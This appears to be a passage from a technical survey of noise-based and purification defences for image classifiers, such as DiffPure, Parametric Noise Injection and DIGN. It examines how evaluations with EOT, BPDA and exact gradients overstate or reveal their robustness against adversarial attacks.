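Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and otherwise testing a deterministic version of the defence alongside the random one. Their argument concerns white-box attackers, and they accept that randomness makes query attacks harder. They also suggest that if a black-box attack does better against the deterministic version, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness. Defences that add small noise can be expected to show this difference every time, because a standard classifier with one fixed noise pattern is about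 as easy to attack as one without noise.

Du and colleagues recommend separating the attack from the scoring. The evaluator saves the final images, then runs each one on enough fresh noise draws for the result to become stable. If the model misreads an image on 60% of draws, an evaluator who uses a single draw has a 40% chance of wrongly concluding that the attack failed. A majority vote over 50 draws reduces that chance to about 10%.

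One of Carlini and colleagues' standard checks is to double the number of iterations and confirm that the success rate stops rising. Under the first-error rule, the rate on a noisy model can keep rising after the search has stalled, because every extra query is another chance of a random error. Re-testing the saved images with fresh noise draws also fixes this problem, because it removes most of the chance successes. Any remaining increase means that the attack needed more iterations.

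## Noise alone against attackers with gradients

Nobody proposes the small-noise defence as protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. Byun and colleagues call small input noise "insufficient to prevent white-box attacks" and expect their defence to work only while the model's parameters are secret. Others added stronger noise during training or inside the network's layers, and some reported robustness to white-box attacks. In later tests, most of the gains from the noise itself disappeared once attackers averaged gradients or used a better attack.

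Small noise fails here because a white-box attacker can compute a perturbation on the classifier without its noise and then use it against the noisy version. Under the linear approximation for transfer attacks, the perturbation changes the margin $c\epsilon/\sigma$ times as much as the noise typically does, where $c$ measures how well the perturbation lines up with the model's gradient. When the attacker uses the model's own gradient, $c$ is close to 1. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the factor is then about 100 on CIFAR-10, where the usual l2 limit $\epsilon$ is 1, and about 500 on ImageNet, where the limit is 5.

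*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment that fits this estimate. Adding noise at σ = 0.01 barely reduced one network's accuracy but made it no more robust. Noise at σ = 0.07 improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

### How many gradients the attacker needs

Against added noise alone, the attacker needs only EOT, not BPDA. The number of gradients to average depends on how much they vary from one noise draw to the next. Let ρ be the average cosine between the gradients from two independent draws at the same image. If the gradients have similar lengths, the average of $M$ of them has a cosine with the true average gradient of about

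$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-\rho}{\rho M}}}$$

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured ρ on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with input noise at σ = 0.1. The average cosine was 0.43 over 100 images, with 32 noise draws per image. By the formula, the cosine with the true average is then about 0.65 for a single gradient and about 0.94 for the mean of ten.

That noise is five to ten times as strong as in the small-noise defence, so gradients in the small-noise defence should agree even more closely. But an ordinarily trained network may have less regular gradients than an adversarially trained one, which would reduce that agreement. Either way, a single gradient should give the attacker a usable direction.

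### Noise during training only

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed Gaussian data augmentation in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. The method adds noise during training but not at prediction time. They made ten noisy copies of each training image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and σ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10. They reasoned that adversarial training strengthens a model in only a few directions around each image, while Gaussian noise covers many directions and makes the model's confidence fall gradually as inputs get further from the image.

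The main white-box test used an incremental version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Augmentation raised accuracy under this attack from 52.1% to 74.0%. The average perturbation needed to change the label rose from 0.20 to 0.44 of the image's l2 length.

The gain already looked less reliable in their transfer tests on CIFAR-10. Augmentation raised accuracy from 51.6% to 60.0% against FGSM examples made on another network. Accuracy fell slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%, against examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest l2 perturbation that causes a misclassification.

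Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their attack directly on it, without adapting the attack. It succeeded on every image. The average perturbation was 30% larger than for an undefended network on MNIST (2.66 compared with 2.04) and 18% larger on CIFAR-10 (0.66 compared with 0.56). Augmentation therefore pushed adversarial examples slightly further away, but by much less than the FGSM results had indicated. The attack didn't need EOT, because a model trained on noisy images still gives the same output for a given image every time.

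### Noise in every layer

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) introduced Random Self-Ensemble, which keeps the noise at prediction time. It adds fresh Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, so each run in effect uses a slightly different network. Byun and colleagues list the usual levels as σ = 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others.

Strong noise has to be added during training as well as at prediction time. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) explains that if noise is added only at prediction time, the network's inputs are unlike those it was trained on, and its accuracy collapses. Small noise avoids this problem only because it changes the inputs so little.

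Random Self-Ensemble also averages its predictions. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes how the defender runs the image through the network several times with new noise, adds up the class probabilities and returns the class with the highest total. Averaging makes the predictions more stable, which also gives the attacker a more stable target.

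The original argument for the defence was that most attacks compute or estimate gradients, so the noise level would control how often they succeed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, tested this with three targeted white-box attacks on CIFAR-10:

- ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and clips the result to the perturbation limit
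- PGD with EOT, averaging ten gradients at each step
- PGD on the network with its noise switched off, followed by a test of the result on the noisy network.

The noise levels recommended for Random Self-Ensemble cut the network's accuracy from 79% to 60%, so the experiment used levels ten times lower, 0.02 and 0.01. Its results are therefore better evidence about weak noise than about the defence as designed.

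Under ordinary PGD, the noise raised the share of failed attacks from 29.2% to 39.9%, averaged over several perturbation limits. But at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 (0.031), the attack succeeded on every image, even though it was targeted.

EOT improved the attacks only marginally. Attacking with the noise switched off worked about as well as EOT and needed only one gradient per step. Wang and colleagues explain that the noisy networks are all variations on one underlying network, so the attacker can use that network as a stand-in for all of them. The small-noise defence has the same weakness more directly, because it leaves the original classifier unchanged.

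### When averaging makes no difference

Wang and colleagues caution that defences that seem insensitive to EOT aren't necessarily resistant to it, so its small effect doesn't show that the noise resists averaging. They varied the number of averaged gradients, and included Gaussian noise three times as strong as in their main test. In their plot, attack success changes least where it is already highest, probably because an attack that succeeds nearly every time has little room to improve.

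Their own defence, hierarchical random switching, splits the network into blocks, trains several versions of each block with different weights, and picks one version of each at random for every run. It does not use Gaussian noise. With two blocks of 30 versions each, there are 900 possible networks and no central one for the attacker to copy. At the 8/255 limit, PGD succeeded on 51.1% of images, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

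That result supports their explanation of why Gaussian noise fails, but it is weaker evidence that switching works. EOT with ten gradients samples at most ten of the 900 networks at each step. Wang and colleagues saw no significant benefit from using more than ten, but by their own argument that lack of improvement proves little. All the attacks were also targeted, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label should do better than 51.1%.

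### Separating the noise from adversarial training

*Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) adds Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of each layer and scales it by a coefficient learned along with the network's other parameters. With ordinary training, the coefficients shrink almost to zero because noise makes the training images harder to fit. The method therefore relies on adversarial training to keep the noise from disappearing.

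This makes its results hard to interpret, since adversarial training improves robustness without any noise. A fair test compares it with a network that has the same adversarial training but no noise. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned a transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000. They attacked with ten steps of PGD and five random restarts, then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S.

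The table gives accuracy for the version with noise in the weights and one coefficient per layer.

| Network and l-infinity limit | Clean, no noise | Clean, noise | PGD, no noise | PGD, noise | PGD with EOT, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 82.9% | 83.2% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.1% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 71.6% | 73.5% | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
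| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add between three and ten points. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks with different placements and numbers of coefficients, and under EOT each did worse than the same network without noise. All the robustness that remained under EOT came from adversarial training.

The noise also raised clean accuracy in all 16 cases. It may have weakened the attacks used during training as well, so the networks learned from easier adversarial examples. That would explain both the higher clean accuracy and the lower robustness.

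The exact figures may depend partly on how many restarts and gradients each attack used. Each restart gives a noisy network another chance to make a random error, which may partly explain why it did worse than the noise-free one. Restarts can't explain the gap between PGD with and without EOT, since both used five. But PGD without EOT used only ten gradients per restart, compared with 250 for EOT on ResNet-50. Gao and colleagues found that many small steps can replace averaging, so running PGD without EOT for more steps might have closed some of the gap.

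Popovic and colleagues chose this defence because it had passed a popular test. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that a defence merely hides its gradients:

- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
- attacks without a perturbation limit fail on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.

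Designers of noise defences had begun to treat the absence of the five signs of obfuscated gradients as proof of robustness. Parametric Noise Injection shows none of these signs, yet it loses its advantage under expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list might not cover every case.

A defence's accuracy can also hold up under EOT when the noise contributes little to it. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise in its last hidden features, and predicted each label by a vote over 100 noise draws. Against 100-step PGD, accuracy was 54.0% without EOT and between 54.4% and 54.6% when the attacker used EOT to average 10, 50 or 100 gradients per step.

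They also report the same network with the noise switched off, which shows how much the noise itself contributed. These are the accuracies against their strongest combination of six attacks, with no option to reject difficult images:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard adversarial training | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| Trained with noise, noise switched off | 80.5% | 50.6% |
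| Trained with noise, noise on | 77.7% | 51.0% |

Training with noise raised accuracy under attack by less than a point. Keeping the noise at prediction time added another 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, switching on the noise left accuracy under attack unchanged at 25.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. The EOT result may have been stable because the noise gave almost no protection for averaging to remove. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the stability to the standard attack's gradients already being reliable, and both explanations can be true.

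Under Square attack, a query attack, the same defence kept 70.4% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for standard adversarial training. Its advantage was about 15 points here and one point when the attacker used gradients, as one would expect if the noise mainly disturbs the attacker's measurements.

### Correlated noise in 2026

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether correlations in the noise affect robustness. The idea came from neuroscience, where brain cells' responses to a repeated stimulus vary in correlated ways. The researchers recorded how an attack changed the activations in one layer of a small network, then added Gaussian noise with the same correlations to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. The noise was therefore strongest in the directions in which the attack changed the activations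 most.

They compared this with two kinds of uncorrelated noise, one that varied in strength between units and one that was equally strong on every unit. All three had the same average variance. The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at an attack strength of 0.16. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Attack | No noise | Equal noise | Scaled by unit | Correlated noise |
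|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| FGSM | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| Square | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

Equal noise, the closest of the three to the defences above, left 59% accuracy against Square attack and 4% against AutoPGD. Correlated noise did much better against gradient attacks, but its 33% may be too high because Preble and colleagues used attacks from a standard toolbox and don't mention EOT. The noise was also heavy enough to reduce clean accuracy significantly, and Gao and colleagues found that EOT's averaging helps an attacker most when the noise is heavy.

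Their description of the method also doesn't make clear whether the attacks used gradients from the noisy network or the original one. If they used the original network's gradients, the figures describe a transfer attack. The white-box attacks did beat Square attack, which is reassuring on one of the five signs, but Parametric Noise Injection had also passed that check.

Even on these figures, adversarial training did better than correlated noise. Under PGD at an attack strength of 0.1, an adversarially trained network had 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for the network with correlated noise. Preble and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept about noise in brains and networks, and don't recommend it as the best available defence.

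### Networks that learn to scatter their gradients

Ye and colleagues did use EOT, and their results for plain noise agree with the older ones. They started from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. Adding input noise at σ = 0.1 lowered this to 39.0%, though some of that drop may come from AutoAttack's first-error scoring rule. Training a slightly larger network from scratch with both noise and adversarial examples gave 46.0%, no better than adversarial training alone.

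In a third version, Ye and colleagues froze the adversarially trained network, inserted small trainable functions called adapters before its activations, and trained only the adapters, using adversarial examples and noise together. This version did far better, raising accuracy under AutoAttack to 70.0%, with clean accuracy at 83.0%. If this result held up, it would be the strongest evidence that Gaussian noise can help against an attacker with gradients.

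With the adapters, the average cosine between the gradients from two noise draws fell from 0.43 to about 0.001, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. By the formula above, an attacker would have to average about 790 of them to get a direction as accurate as one gradient from the network with plain noise. Averaging 30 gives a cosine of only about 0.17 with the true average gradient.

The attacks in the paper averaged far fewer gradients per step than the 790 needed for one good direction. With 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was 74.9% when the attacker averaged five gradients per step, 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. Even the largest of these attacks computed only 600 gradients in total, and accuracy was still falling as the number per step rose. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute many more. Some of the attacks that Gao and colleagues reran had used 30,000 gradients per image,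 enough for 1,500 at each of 20 steps.

A larger attack might not succeed. The gradients may nearly cancel because the average loss is flat around the image, in which case better estimates would help the attack little. But when Ye and colleagues switched off the noise in the adapted network, its accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 37.4%, almost ten points below that of the original network. The adapters had made the underlying network easier to attack, so the high accuracy depends entirely on the noise.

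An attacker could exploit this by building the perturbation on the network without its noise, as Wang and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues report an attack of this kind on their complete system, which also passes the noisy image through a filter.

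## Noise combined with a denoiser, filter or detector under BPDA-EOT

Other defences add a second component after the noise, usually a denoiser or filter, and sometimes a detector that selects which images to clean. Papers reported high robust accuracy under BPDA-EOT for several of these defences. The most frequently re-tested ones lost much of that accuracy when attackers replaced BPDA's approximate gradients with more accurate ones. The remaining accuracy came largely from noise far stronger than that used in the small-noise defence.

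### How purification works

Purification is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which is trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Each prediction takes three steps.

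1. The defender adds Gaussian noise. After $t$ steps of the model's noise schedule, the image $x$ becomes $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \eta$, where η is a standard Gaussian draw and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps. The usual method, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at each of these steps, and a faster one, DDIM, doesn't.
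3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The defender adds noise to mask the perturbation, hoping that the model will then rebuild a normal image without it. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the image's content. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the schedule's 1,000 steps. This corresponds to σ of about 0.17, assuming the schedule described in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) and the usual pixel scaling for diffusion models. That is more than eight times the σ = 0.02 that Qin and colleagues used on ordinary classifiers.

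A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image. If $p$ is the purifier and $f$ the classifier, the chain rule gives, for a fixed noise draw,

$$\nabla_x L(f(p(x))) = J_p(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_z L(f(z)) \big|_{z = p(x)}$$

where $J_p$ is the purifier's Jacobian, the matrix that records how each output value responds to each input value. The purifier runs a large network dozens of times, and computing the gradient through all of those runs often takes more memory than a graphics card has. Many evaluators therefore used BPDA and treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, which replaces $J_p$ with the identity matrix.

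The identity matrix is a poor approximation of the Jacobian of a purifier that works. Such a purifier removes most small changes to its input, and the attacker has to find the few that get through. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix discards the information about which changes those are.

### An early result under BPDA-EOT

*Stochastic Security* reported one of the first strong results for purification. Its purifier is an energy-based model, a network trained to give low "energy" $U$ to images that look like its training data. Starting from the input, the defence takes 1,500 steps of the form

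$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2} \nabla U(x_k) + \tau z_k$$

with τ = 0.01 and a fresh Gaussian draw $z_k$ each time. Every step moves the image towards lower energy and adds some noise. The defence then averages the classifier's scores over 150 such runs.

On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, an ordinarily trained classifier with purification kept 54.9% accuracy under BPDA-EOT. Standard adversarial training kept 45.8% under PGD. Purification needed no change to the classifier, but it lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 84.1%.

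The attack was thorough in most respects, but its weak point was the backward pass, which used the identity approximation throughout. It averaged 15 repeats per step, took 50 steps and restarted five times, which took about two and a half days on four graphics cards. An image counted as broken only if it also fooled the average of 150 runs, so lucky draws had little influence. Extra repeats stopped helping at around 20 to 30.

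Lee and Kim didn't re-attack this defence, but when they re-attacked ADP, a later purifier that also takes noisy steps towards more likely images, its robust accuracy halved.

### What better gradients did

Lee and Kim ran PGD on a fixed sample of 512 CIFAR-10 images for 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients at each step. They computed gradients through the whole defence when memory allowed, and otherwise through a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the adversarial images made with the surrogate on the full defence. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

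| Defence | BPDA | Direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input image. DISCO, a denoiser that doesn't use diffusion, lost all its robustness under BPDA-EOT.

The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method as well as BPDA. The adjoint method saves memory by solving an equation backwards to recover the gradient, but it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim compare adjoint and surrogate gradients under PGD with EOT. Robust accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients, so the source of the gradients accounts for most of the fall.

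DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. Evaluators had treated AutoAttack as the standard test because it works well on models without randomness.

BPDA also failed to separate better purifiers from worse ones. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without steering and with two kinds of steering, and all three versions scored between 74.0% and 75.6% under BPDA. With surrogate gradients, the version without steering scored 38.4% and the other two scored 24.1% and 6.9%, a difference that a designer tuning GDMP against BPDA would have missed. Steering probably hurt because a purifier that stays close to its input also preserves more of the perturbation.

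*DiffAttack* (2023) takes a different approach to the same memory problem. Its attack runs the purifier forwards and backwards one segment at a time, and adds an objective that pushes the purifier towards inaccurate reconstructions.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then attacked DiffPure with full gradients, using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. With 200 steps and 20 repeats, robust accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 81.4% under BPDA and 71.3% in the original evaluation. Doubling the repeats gave 45.6%, and doubling the steps gave 46.2%. Both changes are well within the margin of error, so on this evidence DiffPure's robust accuracy levels off at about 46%.

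That is far below what adversarial training achieves. In Lee and Kim's comparison, adversarially trained classifiers of the same size kept 61% to 63% accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest attack they used on those models. Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy, in one case from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 noise steps and to 53.0% with 200. Against query attacks, by contrast, Qin and colleagues found that adding noise to adversarial training helped in every case.

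DiffPure's figures for l2 attacks held up much better. At a limit of 0.5, robust accuracy was 79.5% under PGD with EOT, about the same as for the adversarially trained models. The certificate formula for randomized smoothing may explain the difference. At σ = 0.17, if the purified classifier labels an image correctly on 99.9% of draws, the certified l2 radius under a majority vote is about 0.5. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 1.7, far outside that radius.

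### How much of the remainder is randomness

DiffPure's remaining 46% could come from the purifier removing perturbations or from the noise hiding the best attack direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*.

They first measured the effect of averaging on four purifiers, using 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10:

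| Purifier | One gradient per step | Ten gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| GDMP | 53.1% | 41.0% |
| DDPM version | 60.3% | 47.3% |
| DDIM version | 54.6% | 42.2% |

Averaging removed 12 or 13 points in each case. The attacks with averaging also computed ten times as many gradients in total, so some of the drop may come from the extra computation, as Gao and colleagues found for other random defences.

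Liu and colleagues then gave the attacker the exact noise values the defence would use. The DDIM version draws noise only once, at the start, and it lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that draw. The DDPM version also draws noise during denoising. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew every draw.

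They conclude that these purifiers are weak at removing perturbations and depend mainly on randomness. This seems right. Any random defence should lose some accuracy when the attacker knows the noise, because a perturbation that has to fool the model on one known draw is easier to find than one that has to work on most draws. But if the purifiers removed perturbations well, an attacker who knew the noise shouldn't have been able to reduce accuracy almost to zero.

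A real attacker can't see the random draws unless the service's random number generator is predictable, a case that Liu and colleagues mention. The remaining 46% therefore counts as protection, and it held with 40 repeats. About 36 points of DiffPure's original 81% under BPDA came from the weakness of the attack, and most of the rest appears to come from heavy noise that the denoiser makes tolerable.

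Purification shows the same gap between query attacks and gradient attacks as simpler noise defences. Lee and Kim designed a purifier that repeats the process eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines ten runs. Its clean accuracy was 90.2%. Square attack lowered this to 89.4%, BPDA-EOT to 88.4%, and PGD with better gradients to 55.8%.

### A detector in front of a denoiser

Lee and Kim's attack has since become a common test for new defences. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), also known as *One Stone, Two Birds*, used it with the same 200 steps and 20 repeats on a defence that combines a detector, a denoiser and Gaussian noise.

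The detector works on batches of about 100 images. It measures how much each batch differs from a set of clean reference images, using the maximum mean discrepancy. If the discrepancy is below a threshold, the whole batch goes straight to an ordinary classifier. Otherwise it goes through a denoiser first. Zhang and colleagues trained the denoiser on adversarial examples with added noise at σ = 0.25.

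On CIFAR-10 the defence had a clean accuracy of 94.2%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 87.1% under BPDA-EOT and 67.5% under PGD with EOT, so the approximate gradients again overstated robustness by about 20 points. Zhang and colleagues report the lower figure as their main result.

The noise accounts for little of the robust accuracy. Under the l-infinity attack, robust accuracy was 67.5% with noise and 65.3% without it. At an l2 limit of 0.5, it was 84.4% with noise and 81.0% without. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the gains of two and three points are probably real.

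It also isn't clear whether the ablation removed noise during training, at prediction time or both, so the gain could come from either or both. The formula for the defence's predictions applies the denoiser to the image without adding noise, while the attack adds fresh noise on every run. If the deployed defence adds no noise, the attack averaged over randomness that the defence doesn't have.

The attack's objective is a bigger problem. As Zhang and colleagues write it, each step moves the images to increase the discrepancy plus 0.01 times the classification loss. A larger discrepancy makes the detector more likely to flag the batch and send it to the denoiser. According to the paper's own theory section, an attacker must reduce the discrepancy to beat the detector. The plus sign may be a misprint, but if the code matches it, the attack partly helped the defence.

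Their test of different thresholds on ImageNet shows that robustness depends heavily on detection. Robust accuracy was 53.8% at a threshold of 0.02 but 0.5% at 0.03, presumably because the attacked batches passed as clean and reached the classifier unprotected. An attacker who lowered the discrepancy only slightly might get the same result at 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the detector is likely to classify a batch as clean if most of its images are clean. An attacker who submits one adversarial image among other users' ordinary ones would then face only the undefended classifier, and could build the perturbation with plain PGD. The detector exists mainly to protect clean accuracy. When every batch went through the denoiser, clean accuracy was 85.1% and robust accuracy was 71.8%, four points higher than with the detector.

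### Noise followed by a filter

A filter is a cheaper way to clean up the noise than a generative model. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.032, or σ of about 0.18, and then apply a bilateral filter 10 to 100 times. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$I'(p) = \frac{1}{W_p} \sum_{q} I(q) \, \exp\left(-\frac{\|p - q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{|I(p) - I(q)|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

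The first weight is larger for nearby pixels and the second is larger for pixels of similar colour, so the filter smooths flat areas without blurring edges. $W_p$ makes the weights add up to 1. The network receives noisy, filtered images during both training and prediction.

Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering block different attacks. Noise should defeat adversarial examples that lie in thin threads, because a random shift moves the image off the thread, while a filter should defeat those far from the original image by pulling them back towards it. They derive bounds for idealised versions of both, but describe their conclusions about the shape of real adversarial regions as qualitative and untested.

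The ablation used an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and a perturbation limit of 0.03. The attack with EOT took 50 steps and averaged only two gradients per step, while the ordinary attack took ten steps with one gradient per step.

| Defence | Clean | One step (FGSM) | Ten steps, no averaging | 50 steps, two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
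| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Most of the gain came from the noise, and the filter added about seven points under the strongest of these attacks. But with noise, the one-step attack succeeded more often than the ten-step one, which is one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed. A slightly stronger attack halved the accuracy of both noisy versions, and two repeats are far too few to show how far accuracy would fall.

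On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with stronger noise, the filter made almost no difference. Under the same kind of attack, accuracy was 36.1% with noise alone and 37.1% with noise followed by the filter, and these results varied by about three points between runs.

Stalder and colleagues got their main results by combining the preprocessor with adversarial training. They tested several sizes of Wide ResNet (WRN) on CIFAR-10 with standard AutoAttack and with a version that uses EOT.

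| Network | No preprocessor, standard | Preprocessor, standard | Preprocessor, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

For the smallest network, EOT cut the gain from nine points to four. The largest network scored 74.3% without EOT, above the best published result the paper cites, 73.7%, which came from a larger model without random noise. With EOT it scored 73.0%, below that result. It reached this level with much less training, so the preprocessor may still be useful, but the claim of higher robust accuracy holds only against an attack that ignores the noise.

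Ye and colleagues later trained their own copy of the WRN-28-4 version and attacked it using AutoAttack with 20 repeats and exact gradients. Its robust accuracy was 59.4%, about one point above the 58.3% that Stalder and colleagues reported for the same network without the preprocessor. Most of the original nine-point gain disappeared. The two groups trained their models separately and used different test images, so a difference of one or two points means little.

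Stalder and colleagues also built an attack for their own defence, called TABPDA, which runs the image through the filter without adding noise and computes gradients at the result. They reason that because the noise has a mean of zero, the filtered clean image is the defence's true average output.

That would be correct for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter isn't linear. At σ = 0.18, the noise makes neighbouring pixel values differ by about 0.25, whereas most of the filter passes treat pixels as similar only if their values differ by no more than about 0.05. The filter therefore averages very different sets of pixels in a noisy image and a clean one, so TABPDA optimises for a slightly wrong target. TABPDA also ran for at most ten steps.

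The preprocessor still gained at least 5.5 points under every attack Stalder and colleagues plotted, including TABPDA. But its extra advantage at larger perturbations disappeared under TABPDA, and they acknowledge that this advantage may come from gradient masking in the filter.

### The complete DIGN system

Ye and colleagues added the filter from this work after the noise in their defence, DIGN. With adapters that scatter the gradients from different noise draws, the defence had already reached 70.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Applying the filter 50 times at prediction time raised this to 76.1%, with clean accuracy at 82.3%. The filter also made the defence less sensitive to averaging. Under PGD, going from five to 30 repeats lowered accuracy by six points without the filter and by less than one point with it.

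These are the results for the complete system on CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Gradients | Length | Repeats | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Exact | 20 steps | 20 | 79.6% |
| PGD with a margin loss | Exact | 100 steps | 20 | 78.3% |
| AutoAttack (two gradient attacks) | Exact | 100 steps each | 20 | 76.1% |
| Adapted TABPDA | Noise off, filter treated as identity | 20 steps | 1 | 75.8% |
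| Square | None | 5,000 queries | 20 | 75.7% |

This evaluation appears more careful than most. The attacks use the average of 20 exact gradients, and Ye and colleagues re-tested the images from every attack except AutoAttack on fresh noise. AutoAttack had one restart. The close agreement between the last three rows also looks reassuring, and they take it as support for the defence.

The ranking of the attacks is less reassuring, because it suggests that PGD got little use out of the exact gradients. The adapted TABPDA computed only 20 approximate gradients per image, yet it beat PGD with 400 exact ones by almost four points. Square attack, which uses no gradients, also beat both versions of PGD. A larger budget could explain Square's result, since it could run the model up to 100,000 times per image, but it can't explain TABPDA's, because TABPDA had a much smaller budget than PGD.

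The l2 results show the same pattern. At a limit of 0.5, PGD lowered the accuracy of the original adversarially trained network from 82.2% to 58.2%, but that of DIGN only from 82.3% to 82.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, DIGN scored 42.3% both with and without the attack. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this. At σ = 0.1, the smoothing formula certifies a radius of 0.5 only if the model misclassifies the image on fewer than about one noise draw in 3.5 million. Either the adapters have made the network unusually stable or the attack found no useful direction. Ye and colleagues give results for only one limit per distance measure, so they don't show whether the attacks succeed when the change to the image is unlimited.

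One argument in the defence's favour is that the average loss may really be flat around most images, at least along the paths that these attacks take. If the filter leaves the gradients as scattered as before, averaging 20 of them gives a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true average gradient. But each AutoAttack run computes 2,000 gradients over its 100 steps, and averaging that many would give a cosine of about 0.8 if that true gradient stayed the same throughout. An attack with many steps should therefore have found a strong, consistent direction if there was one.

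The adapted TABPDA could have helped settle this, but it has the same flaw as the original because the filter treats clean and noisy images differently. Ye and colleagues also don't report whether the images it produced fooled the system with the noise switched off. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of check to distinguish a weak attack from the effect of the noise.

According to Ye and colleagues, the defence most similar to DIGN is DRIFT, by Guesmi and Shafique. DRIFT puts a random ensemble of learned filters in front of a frozen classifier and explicitly trains the filters to produce different gradients. DIGN's gradients scatter without a training term for this. Both defences leave a pretrained classifier intact behind or beneath the part that scatters the gradients, and an attacker who has the weights can use that classifier directly.

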